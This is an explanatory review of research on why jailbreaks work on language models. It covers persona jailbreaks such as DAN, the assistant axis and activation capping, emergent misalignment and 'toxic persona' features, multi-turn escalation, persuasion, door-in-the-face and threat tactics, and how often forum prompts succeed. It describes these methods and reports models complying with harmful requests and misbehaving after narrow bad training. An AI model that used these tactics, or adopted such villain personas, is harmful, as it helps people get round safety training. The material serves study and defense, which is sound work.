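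To separate a request's goal from its framing, researchers built pairs of prompts with the same goal in different framings, and pairs with the same framing around different goals. They then trained a small program to split a model's activations into two lists of numbers, one that should match when prompts share a goal and another that should match when they share a framing. They didn't aim for complete separation, because not every goal makes sense in every framing. In the models they studied, the signals for goal and framing were strongest at different stages of the computation.

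Their detector, FrameShield, uses the framing list to flag prompts whose framing looks unusual. They report that it detected disguised jailbreaks better than existing methods across several model families. It doesn't need to recognise every harmful goal, which is useful if the disguise has weakened the harm reading. But a detector that relied on framing alone would have trouble with ordinary fiction, like the gladiator story.

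## Does playing a character change what the model will do?

On the character view, a model that plays a ruthless hacker answers as a ruthless hacker would. When DAN worked, the harm reading stayed high and the refusal reading was low, but neither reading shows which character the model was writing as. Researchers have since found directions that track character. They can use these to check whether a persona jailbreak moves a model away from its usual assistant character, and whether moving it back makes its replies safer.

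### Finding a character in the activations

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced a way to find the direction of a single trait, such as evil, flattery or a tendency to make things up. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated process has the model write replies with and without the trait, and the direction is the difference between the averages for the two sets, as it was for refusal. Researchers can then strengthen the trait by adding the direction or weaken it by subtracting the direction.

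*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that prompts and further training both move a model along these directions. Asking a model to be evil and training it to be evil therefore seem to work partly through the same mechanism.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to jailbreaks. In a model that researchers had trained to be evil, persona jailbreaks strongly raised the reading on the evil direction, while plain harmful requests failed and left the reading near normal. This is a weak test of the character view because the model already had an evil character to bring out. The readings also came from the replies, so a harmful reply might score as more evil than a refusal whatever caused it.

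In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had three open models (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, with 27 to 70 billion weights) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 replies. Another model discarded the replies that were out of character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest.

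They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from characters like bards and ghosts to characters like reviewers and consultants. The researchers had left the default assistant out of this analysis, and when they added it, it landed almost at the consultants' end. The main difference between characters therefore seems to be how much they resemble the assistant.

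For their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction that points much the same way, which they called the assistant axis. They calculated it by averaging the default assistant's activations and subtracting the average for all the fully played roles.

The axis also affects base models. When the researchers pushed two of them towards the assistant end and had them complete "My job is to", the models more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant. The assistant character seems to build on helpful people in the training text, which broadly fits the view in janus's *Simulators*.

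### Moving a model away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name. It answered that it was Qwen, a large language model. When they steered its activations away from the assistant persona, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. With stronger steering, it called itself C-17 and wrote about praying to the god of the code. Strong steering also made Llama's and Gemma's replies mystical and poetic.

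The researchers next tested 1,100 persona jailbreaks, each pairing a system prompt that assigned a character with a question for that character to answer. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the replies were harmful. When the models got the questions without the characters, 0.5% to 4.5% of the replies were harmful.

Playing a character has a large effect on what the model will do, but some character jailbreaks may not have had to overcome a refusal. In one, Llama played an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. It suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, whereas an ordinary assistant could answer the same question by suggesting a boycott. The character changed the content of the answer, as the character view predicts, and people who think of a jailbreak as a way past a barrier would misdescribe this case.

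When the researchers pushed Llama back towards the assistant, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. In general, pushing models towards the assistant greatly reduced harmful answers but raised refusals only slightly, and only in some models. The assistant axis is therefore probably not just the refusal direction.

In another experiment, a model answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request. The model tended to give more harmful answers in roles farther from the assistant, but the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

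That difference is good evidence for the character view. Both roles put the same kind of frame around the same requests, so they should have worked about equally well if the frame were only a disguise. The result roughly matches the prediction that a priest who thinks a ritual is a sin will leave it out of the poem.

### Holding the model near the assistant

If persona jailbreaks work by moving a model away from the assistant, preventing the move should stop them. Lu and colleagues did this with a method they call activation capping, which changes the activations h as follows:

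h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant axis scaled to length one, h · v is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model's position is 3, the formula moves it two units towards the assistant. If the position is 7, nothing changes.

The researchers set τ near the assistant's average position and applied the limit in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Combined scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. The researchers tried many settings and picked the ones that did best on these measures, so the result may be somewhat overstated.

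So leaving the assistant character is a large part of how these jailbreaks work, but not all of it, since about two in five of the harmful replies remained. Capped Qwen still took on a role, but then steered the user towards something ethical or refused. None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and none reasoned in writing before answering.

### Villains in the training text

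In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when training changes a model's character. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The researchers trained versions of GPT-4o on thousands of examples of insecure code or of bad advice in a single field. When they asked a version trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

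To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations into separate patterns called features. Of 2.1 million features, they tested the 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training. The feature that most controlled the bad behaviour is normally active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it improved the badly trained versions. Jailbreaks that assign a persona also activate it strongly.

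The researchers gave similar training to o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing. References to a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or DAN sometimes appeared in its reasoning. By then the jailbreakers' character was presumably part of the text that models learn from.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model give bad answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

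This evidence supports the idea that a model learns many characters from its training text and that later influences can bring out the bad ones. It gives much weaker support to the Waluigi claim that training a model to be good makes the opposite character easier to call up. LessWrong's page on the effect counts most jailbreaks, including DAN, as examples, but a villain learned from the training text alone would look the same in a chat as one that safety training had made easier to call up.

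Wang and colleagues came closer to a test by repeating their experiments on OpenAI models trained to be helpful without being trained to refuse. If learning to be safe makes the opposite easier to bring out, these models should have been harder to turn bad. When trained on fixed examples of bad advice, the helpful-only GPT-4o turned bad about as easily as the ordinary one. With reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for its own bad answers, the helpful-only o3-mini turned bad more easily than the ordinary one.

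Nardo could reply that these models had still learned to be helpful, so they still had a good character to reverse. The experiments also changed the models through training, while the Waluigi claim is mostly about prompts. A better test would be to try the same persona jailbreaks on a model before and after it learned a good trait.

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo also argued that training on human ratings can't remove a bad character who behaves well while people are rating him. A commenter replied that such training wouldn't strengthen him either, because he would get the same ratings as a good character.

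There is also evidence against the idea that a model gets stuck in a bad character. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had started giving bad answers after learning to write insecure code, and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of bad answers fell to 0.1%.

Characters can fade within a conversation too. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and at first it answered every unethical question. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, the model's activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused half of the requests for help getting a fake passport. According to Nardo's original argument, the first unethical answer should have permanently ruled out the well-behaved character.

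Nardo's account of where the bad characters come from has held up better. Nardo stressed that stories are full of villains, and the features that Wang's and Vetter's teams found respond to that sort of text. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers a mathematical mechanism for the Waluigi effect, but that doesn't show that the effect occurs in real models.

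### Do conversations gather momentum?

Jailbreakers often talked as if a chat gathers momentum that only starting a new one can reset. Lu and colleagues tested how far models move away from the assistant character during a conversation by having other AI models play users for up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to that character when users wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it when users talked about emotional troubles or pressed them about whether they were conscious.

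However, the latest message mattered most. The content of a user's message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the assistant axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If drift carried over from one reply to the next, the model's earlier position should have mattered more. The effects of the latest message and the earlier conversation are hard to separate completely, because what a user writes next depends on what came before.

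Jailbreakers cared most about gradual escalation. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied a small Llama model and a version hardened against jailbreaks. The hardening cut the average success rate of single-message attacks to 3.8%, but automated escalation still worked 54.2% of the time, according to a model whose scoring the researchers found imperfect.

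The researchers then examined five successful conversations that they had written by hand. They kept the final harmful reply the same and varied how much of the preceding conversation they gave the model. A classifier trained on the model's activations in single-message exchanges judged each token of the reply. It labelled fewer tokens harmful as the model received more of the conversation, and the number usually dropped sharply as soon as the researchers included one earlier exchange.

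Building up slowly therefore changes how the model represents its answer, but splitting the text into separate turns seems to matter little. When the researchers put the whole conversation into one message, the readings were nearly identical and the jailbreak generally still worked. Hiding the model's own earlier replies made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations and hardly affected it in others. The jailbreakers were right that the earlier text helps, but it can help without a series of turns in which the model cooperates.

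In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) tested three models with three automated escalation methods. As the conversations went on, the models' activations separated harmful conversations from harmless ones more clearly, but this signal was only weakly related to refusal.

Bullwinkel's team looked at the reply and compared it with single-message exchanges, while Husieva and Alvarez looked at the end of the user's message and got their clearest readings from a direction based on long conversations. The activations may reflect where a conversation is heading while the reply still resembles harmless text. Later requests may also simply be more explicit, as Husieva and Alvarez suggest. Neither team changed these activations to see whether the model would then refuse, so it's still uncertain why escalation works.

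Long conversations can also change a model when nobody is trying to jailbreak it. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took a real coding session with 1,242 user turns, copied it at 12 points and asked each copy a few unrelated questions. A model that would normally deny having preferences might now name Python as its favourite programming language. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like it was. The session lowered the scores of 17 of 23 models by at least 0.3 points compared with meaningless filler text of the same length.

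In a larger set of 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first point checked and then declined slightly, which momentum doesn't easily explain. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be the presence of real work in the context rather than the history of one particular chat. The size of the shift is less certain, because AI judges disagreed even about its direction in the larger set. It also varies between recent models. In September 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly shifted at all. These scores measure tone, so they aren't direct evidence of how the models respond to harmful requests.

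Starting a new chat does reset a model, because it removes the old text, unless the chatbot carries over notes from earlier chats. Shortening the chat is less reliable. Coding tools often replace the early part of a long session with a summary, and across 169 such summaries the average score barely changed. A short reminder that the model is an AI assistant restored the usual tone in nearly every model. Repeating the instructions did too, so the reminder may not have worked by restoring a character.

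### One hidden self, or many characters?

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models that left the assistant persona took on many different characters. If a jailbreak released a self that training had trapped, much the same self should appear however the model left that persona. Besides Alex Carter and C-17, the characters included Qwen's economist born in São Paulo. Qwen tended to invent human lives, Gemma preferred nonhuman characters, and Llama produced both about equally.

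The badly trained versions of GPT-4o aren't evidence of a single self either. Wang and colleagues found ten features that could make the model misbehave, and the kind of misbehaviour depended on the feature. The toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did lead to factual errors.

The assistant may persist when a model plays a role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had a small Gemma model play a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. Many of the features associated with the assistant stayed active in all four roles. One of them, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of the samples for every role. These features were mostly absent when the model wrote stories instead.

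The roles also involved what the researchers call immersive simulation mode. One of its main features was active in 4.3% of ordinary assistant samples, but in 45% to 100% of the samples for each role. When the researchers suppressed it, the replies read like an assistant trying to play a part. A second small model showed the same broad pattern. But none of the four roles was a villain, and the researchers didn't test jailbreaks.

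*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes AI agents that had lost the system prompt assigning them a persona. Some seemed to be behaving normally, but when researchers asked ten of them who they were, all ten said Claude. That answer may have come from the software running the agents, which used Claude as its assistant identity. Even so, the researchers didn't have to free the agents from Claude to find out what was underneath the assigned persona.

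A model's confession of a secret self can also come from fiction. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's written reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock goal for dangerous AIs in fiction. The researchers think Claude's training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal.

People who believe in a hidden self have a better argument than screenshots of DAN. They can say that the self is whatever plays these characters. Finding many characters doesn't refute this, since one actor can play many roles. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a LessWrong post, discusses this idea as the "masked shoggoth" view, after a popular picture of an alien creature in a friendly mask. On this view, the model has aims of its own and plays the assistant because doing so is useful.

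There is some evidence that preferences can extend beyond a single character. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which, as Clément Dumas interprets it on LessWrong, Claude's persona steers text towards an outcome it prefers even outside the assistant's own turn. Marks and colleagues also warn that current tools may be best at finding features the model learned from ordinary text. If later training creates something stranger, researchers could be missing it.

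The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up most of what the jailbreakers believed. They thought they had met the hidden self because DAN talked like an escaped prisoner. If the real self is behind every character, DAN is just another character, and his complaints about OpenAI are no better evidence about that self than the assistant's politeness is. And in Dumas's example, the preferences that persist are the assistant's. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model has aims beyond those of its characters. They contrast the shoggoth with an "operating system" view, on which the model runs the assistant as a simulation and has no aims of its own.

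### Jailbreaks without a character

Some jailbreaks contain no character. Researchers have used automated searches to find near-nonsense strings that make open models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues admit that these look like a problem for their account, since gibberish gives no reason to expect a less scrupulous assistant. They suggest that the string exploits a bug in the model and disrupts its portrayal of the assistant, as getting a novelist drunk might disrupt the portrayal of a character. The search selects strings that make a reply open with agreement, and after that the most plausible continuation is an assistant who complies.

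The second half of this explanation fits what is known about the first words of a reply. The first half is less satisfying because no jailbreak could count against the character view if those with a character count as support and those without one count as bugs. Requests hidden in computer code don't need this explanation, since a model that misses the harm could answer them while remaining the same assistant.

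A weaker assistant character might account for some of the other cases. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the direction for the assistant had an average length of 17.5 in languages with plenty of training text and 8.9 in those with little, where it also resembled the English direction less. If models refuse less reliably in languages with little training text, a weaker assistant character may be one reason. But the models also know those languages less well, which could explain both the shorter direction and the less reliable refusals.

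Activation capping, which holds a model near its assistant persona, could test whether the character view also explains jailbreaks that don't assign a persona. Lu and colleagues measured its effect only on jailbreaks that do. If capping also stopped nonsense strings and requests in rarer languages, the character view would explain those too. If the model stayed near the assistant persona and still complied, they would need another explanation.

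## Do threats, bribes and persuasion work on a model?

If the persuasion view is right, an appeal that works on people should also make a model more likely to answer, even when the request is undisguised. The largest tests of this come from a group based at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The group includes Robert Cialdini, the psychologist who set out seven principles of persuasion in his book *Influence*.

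### Seven principles of influence

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. Each persuasive prompt had a control prompt of similar length and tone. To test authority, for example, the user said that a famous AI developer had promised the model would help, while in the control the promise came from a man who knew nothing about AI. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

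The group's stricter follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three newer models, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. The researchers dropped the requests for insults and asked how to make six regulated substances. They ran 126,000 conversations, 500 for each combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt version. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, counting partial answers that left out details such as quantities.

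| Principle | Regulated substances, three models (2026) | Insult, GPT-4o mini (2025) | Lidocaine, GPT-4o mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (an expert is involved) | 25% → 35% | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% |
| Commitment (the model has granted a smaller request) | 47% → 83% | 18.8% → 100% | 0.7% → 100% |
| Liking (praise) | 19% → 26% | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% |
| Reciprocity (the user has done a favour) | 24% → 31% | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% |
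| Scarcity (time is short) | 54% → 63% | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57% → 76% | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% |
| Unity (a shared identity, such as family) | 23% → 45% | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% |

In the 2026 study, compliance rose for all seven principles on all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. This is hard to explain on the layer view, because a filter should treat a question about making a drug the same way whoever asks it.

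Escalating in small steps, as some jailbreakers did, was the strongest tactic in both studies. Flattery was among the weakest in the 2026 study. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, though, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the prompt.

They also chose substances that the models sometimes refused to explain. Persuasion clearly changed the outcome in some of these borderline cases, but it may have little effect on a request that a model always refuses.

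The average effect fell from about 39 percentage points in the first study to 16 in the second. Newer models may be harder to persuade, but the researchers also changed the requests and many of the prompts. Even within the first study, adding three more insults and two more drugs reduced the average effect to 28 points. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion helped in only about half of conversations, and in the rest the model tended to comply or refuse either way.

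### The chemistry student's sister

The most striking result came from asking Claude Haiku 4.5 about a steroid. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online journal, the model complied 6% of the time when the request came from an unknown woman and 66% of the time when it came from "your sister".

The prompt had first told Claude that it was a chemistry student, and the sister was that student's. Both versions of the prompt assigned this role, so the role alone can't explain the difference in results. But the character view explains it at least as well as the persuasion view, because a student in a story would probably help his sister with a chemistry question. The published examples for authority, liking and social proof also cast the model as a chemistry student.

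In the 2025 study, the user told GPT-4o mini that it felt like family, without asking it to play a character. The model then agreed to insult the user 46.5% of the time, up from 2.1%. An appeal can therefore work without role-play, at least for a mild request to an older model.

### Three readings of the same result

A model that yields to an appeal might have something like social motives, such as a tendency to return favours, whether or not it feels anything. It might instead be imitating how people in its training text respond to such appeals. Or the added words might change the reply simply by changing the context, without persuading the model.

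Meincke and colleagues favour the second reading, though they say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. Models are trained on text in which many people defer to experts, return favours and keep their commitments. Human raters then reward replies that seem polite and cooperative.

The control prompts give the third reading some support. All seven controls for lidocaine made the same request without the persuasive element, yet compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. Changing the supposedly neutral wording affected compliance more than most of the persuasion did.

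One control for the insult is especially hard to explain as persuasion. The user said that only 8% of other language models had agreed to call people names, which ought to discourage a model that follows its peers. GPT-4o mini complied 90.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% when the user just asked for the insult. The prompt also said that the request was for a study and that the user didn't mind, which probably made the request look harmless.

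If any extra text works, though, nonsense should work as well as an appeal. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five open models. The researchers gave each model two harmless but contradictory instructions, such as arguing that remote work helps productivity and arguing that it hurts productivity. Without any added text, the models usually tried to do both. The researchers then put a short phrase before the second instruction, either a social appeal or meaningless filler of similar length.

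The filler also changed the replies, and Qwen models sometimes used it as a heading. But all five models followed only the second instruction more often with the appeals than with the filler, with relative increases of between 43% and 233%. The meaning of the words therefore matters, which rules out the simplest version of the third reading.

A more careful version of the theory is still defensible. Someone who claims to be the system administrator gives the model a reason to put one instruction first, and the model can act on that reason without any wish to please. Geng and colleagues also avoided requests that a model would refuse, so their results are little evidence about overcoming safety training. In their tests, appeals to reciprocity were among the most effective tactics and social proof was among the least, roughly the reverse of the Wharton group's 2026 results, so a jailbreaker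 couldn't safely assume that tactics rank the same way across different kinds of task.

Some evidence favours the second reading over the first. In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), Meincke and his co-author Dan Shapiro say that a model is more likely to do something if told that a survey of people recommended it, but not if told that a survey of AIs did. We might expect a model with social motives of its own to treat other AIs as its peers, whereas its training text mostly shows people following people. The evidence isn't decisive, because a model could have a motive to please humans in particular. GPT-4o mini was also slightly more willing to insult the user when told that 92% of other models had complied than when told that 8% had.

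Meincke and Shapiro also say that compliance falls sharply when a model detects a tactic. In the 2026 study, one model wrote in its reasoning that the user was "trying to butter me up". This fits both the first and second readings, because people resist tactics they notice, and many characters in stories do too.

The researchers made some appeals subtler to get around the problem, for instance by hiding the time pressure in a long list of dull information. Their results therefore apply to prompts they adapted to these models. A hobbyist who types in capitals that it's an emergency may do worse, and could even make a refusal more likely.

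Researchers could help separate the readings by keeping the sister in the prompt but adding that the student hates her and never does what she asks. If the word "sister" only makes the request look domestic and innocent, the model should comply about as often as before. If the model is reproducing how people behave, it should comply less often. A motive belonging to the model itself shouldn't depend on the student's relatives at all. To test for one, researchers could address an appeal directly to the model while it plays several different characters, and check whether the effect stays the same.

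### Asking for too much first

People are often more likely to grant a small request after refusing a large one. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique, and in the original 1975 experiment it raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested it on nine models in August 2026.

The small request asked the model for its opinion on which institution of a given type most deserved a particular criticism. The large request asked it to rank all of them, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed foolish or brainwashed. The table shows how often six of the models granted the small request on its own, after a harmless question on the same topic, and after the large request.

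| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the large request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The technique helped with four of the five Claude models. It backfired with Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made no clear difference to the other two. All of these models presumably learned from a lot of similar human writing, so the second reading can't fully explain the results. How each company trained its assistant probably matters too.

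One human pattern appeared in all nine models. In people, the second request has to be a concession, a step down from the first, for the tactic to work. Jordan compared a related large first request with an equally extreme one on another subject, and the related request led to more compliance, by 0.7 to 22.8 percentage points depending on the model. Some of that gap could come from the change of subject, which Jordan didn't test separately.

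Jordan's explanation is that a model keeps to the position it took in its last reply. A model that refused because no objective ranking exists can give one opinion without contradicting itself, but one that refused to write something usable, such as instructions or code, would contradict itself by writing a smaller version. This resembles human consistency, but it could also come from a model continuing its own text. None of the 5,400 replies to the door-in-the-face conversations mentioned a persuasion tactic, so the models that became less willing don't seem to have noticed the tactic.

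Answering the harmless question made all nine models less likely to grant the next request, which bears on the hobbyists' belief in small steps. GPT-5 mini's compliance rate fell from 46.0% to 11.5%. In the Wharton experiments, the same model's rate rose from 32.7% to 65.8% after it answered an easier question about a related drug. The two studies used very different requests, but together they suggest that the earlier answer probably has to resemble the one the user wants next.

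That makes commitment a doubtful explanation for the success of small steps. The model can also follow a previous answer about a similar drug as an example in the context, without any wish to be consistent. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that gradual escalation generally still worked when they pasted the whole conversation into a single message. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show a model the same earlier answer, attributed either to the model or to somebody else, since only the model's own answer should create a commitment.

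Jordan also tried the large-then-small sequence on requests, mostly for usable material, that models had sometimes refused in public tests. It didn't clearly raise compliance in any of the six models tested, and it lowered Opus 5's by 13.3 points. Changing the request had a much larger effect. Jordan rewrote 265 of the requests for usable material to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the models then answered 263 of them every time. Someone who softens a request after a refusal may think their tact worked, when the model answered because they had asked for something else.

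### Threats and tips

Threats were the most famous part of DAN 5.0, which took points from the character for refusing, but researchers have tested them less directly than the other tactics. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that threats were generally less effective on GPT-3.5 than logical arguments or appeals to authority.

The closest recent test is medical. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that they were hospital staff and asked them to do things like ignore an allergy alert or proceed without a patient's consent. The models chose among four actions, two of them unsafe. Some prompts added pressure based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter ordered people to give electric shocks. The threat was that refusing would affect the staff member's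 evaluation.

Over about ten million answers, the models chose an unsafe action 14.3% of the time without pressure, 16.0% when a superior gave the order, and 15.3% when assured that someone else would take responsibility. The rate under threats was below 15.3%, so threats added at most about one percentage point. A one-sentence reminder to check or escalate anything unsafe had a much larger effect, lowering the no-pressure rate to 8.3%.

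The figures need some caution because the overall rate reported for prompts without the reminder, 16.6%, is higher than the rate for any single kind of pressure. Choosing from a list is also different from writing out an answer the model would normally refuse to give, and a poor evaluation is a mild threat compared with death. Even so, a model that feared punishment much as people do should have reacted more strongly.

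*Call Me A Jerk* and its successor didn't test threats or bribes. Members of the Wharton group studied threatening and tipping models in another 2025 report, but they measured how accurately the models answered questions. A threat could make a model more accurate without making it more likely to answer a forbidden question, or the other way round, so those experiments are only indirect evidence about DAN.

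*Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Samancioglu, 2025) is even less helpful because it measured features such as the length and formality of replies to ordinary tasks. It also classed telling the model that it was the expert as a threat.

In the refusal experiments, the closest thing to a bribe is a favour the user has already done, which raised compliance by seven points in 2026. A promise of payment is different because the model can't receive or spend the money. *Artificial Effort* (2026) describes a good way to study such promises, which is to offer models pay for each correct answer, with and without asking them to behave like a human. If the offer had an effect only when the model was imitating a human, that would support the second reading over a motive of the model's own. Researchers could test refusals the same way by replacing the tasks with requests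 that models sometimes decline.

### Was DAN afraid?

SessionGloomy thought the points system scared DAN into submission. The idea has some basis, because Anthropic researchers have found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to 171 emotion concepts. Changing the activations along these directions changes the model's behaviour. For instance, steering it towards desperation can make it more likely to take extreme measures.

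It is less clear that these directions represent emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) points out that the researchers derived them from stories Claude wrote about characters feeling each emotion. A story about a frightened character usually contains something frightening, so a "fear" direction might track danger in the text instead of fear.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) makes a different objection, that Claude's emotion directions lack two features of human emotions. In people, the same emotion produces different patterns of brain activity in different situations, and emotions change how the brain works, for example by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions. The paper argues that a fear direction that stays consistent across situations looks more like a learned meaning than an emotion. This is a strict standard, and a direction that fails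 it could still affect whether a model complies.

To show that fear explained DAN's compliance, researchers would need to find that the threat raised both the fear reading and the jailbreak's success rate, and that removing the fear direction eliminated the extra successes. They could also give the character another way to keep its points, such as solving a harmless puzzle. A character afraid of losing points should often choose the puzzle, while a model that had only learned that threats lead to obedience would be more likely to answer the forbidden question. None of these studies ran such a test.

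"Fear" was a fair description of how DAN sometimes wrote, but there was little evidence that it explained why ChatGPT complied. Gorrell found that frightened writing didn't always come with compliance, and the small effect of threats in the hospital experiment suggests that they may not have done much to make ChatGPT comply either.

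## How often shared jailbreaks worked, and whether the recipe mattered

The trial-and-error view implies that recipes often stop working, that many of their ingredients do nothing and that having a theory doesn't help. Researchers have at least partly tested each prediction, and their results help show how much to trust the communities' own reports of success.

### Novices and experts

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to get a believable fake news story out of GPT-3.5. The researchers classed the half who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or lower out of 10 as novices, and the rest as experts. They explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples. Participants could try as many or as few prompts as they liked, and half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write them.

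Annotators scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer. The experts' best attempts were more likely than the novices' to score 2 or 3, and some novices got only refusals. But many novices succeeded too, and help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the fake story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and none of these plain requests worked. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, which also failed. Forty-one experts imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing the same excuses or character names, including DAN. The paper gives this share as 95.3%, although 41 out of 46 is 89%.

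So knowledge seems to have helped, but it may have been knowledge of recipes rather than of why they work. The novices' prompts are more interesting evidence against the trial-and-error view. Without seeing any examples, some novices came up with the kinds of disguise and role play that circulated online, and their prompts were more varied than the experts'. Several novices claimed in their prompts that the fake story would protect people, for instance by helping them recognise fakes. Every novice who made this claim got at least one detailed answer.

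"At least one" is an easy standard to meet when people can try as often as they like. Persistence alone could also explain the experts' higher scores, because a person's best score can only rise with more attempts, and one of the study's two measures added up the scores from every attempt. The participants rated their own expertise, and they all had the same task on the same model. The task was probably easy, since it asked for misinformation, the kind of request that most often got past refusals in the researchers' other tests.

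### Forum prompts on newer models

Even for 2023 models, estimates of how often shared jailbreaks worked differed widely. Yu and colleagues tried 448 jailbreaks from sites such as Jailbreak Chat, FlowGPT, Reddit and Discord on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, leaving out prompts that forum users had voted down. The average success rate was between 20% and 29%, depending on the type of jailbreak, even though any reply except a refusal counted as a success. Shen and colleagues had found an average of 68.5% on both GPT models with prompts from many of the same sites, but they took theirs from the largest clusters and asked different questions.

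Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) found much lower success rates in *PrompTrend*, which tested newer prompts and models. Between January and May 2025 they gathered jailbreaks from online communities and kept 198 after removing near-duplicates. They changed each prompt in 71 ways, for example by translating it, encoding it or adding an emotional appeal, and sent the variants to nine OpenAI and Anthropic models.

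| Source | Prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 62 | 2.1% |
| Security forums | 15 | 1.7% |
| GitHub | 36 | 1.3% |

The overall success rate was 2.0%, ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The models clearly refused only 52.9% of the time. Another 44.9% of the replies were ambiguous or partly compliant, and Gasmi and colleagues didn't count these as successes. If they had counted everything except a refusal as a success, as Yu and colleagues did, the rate would have been about 47%.

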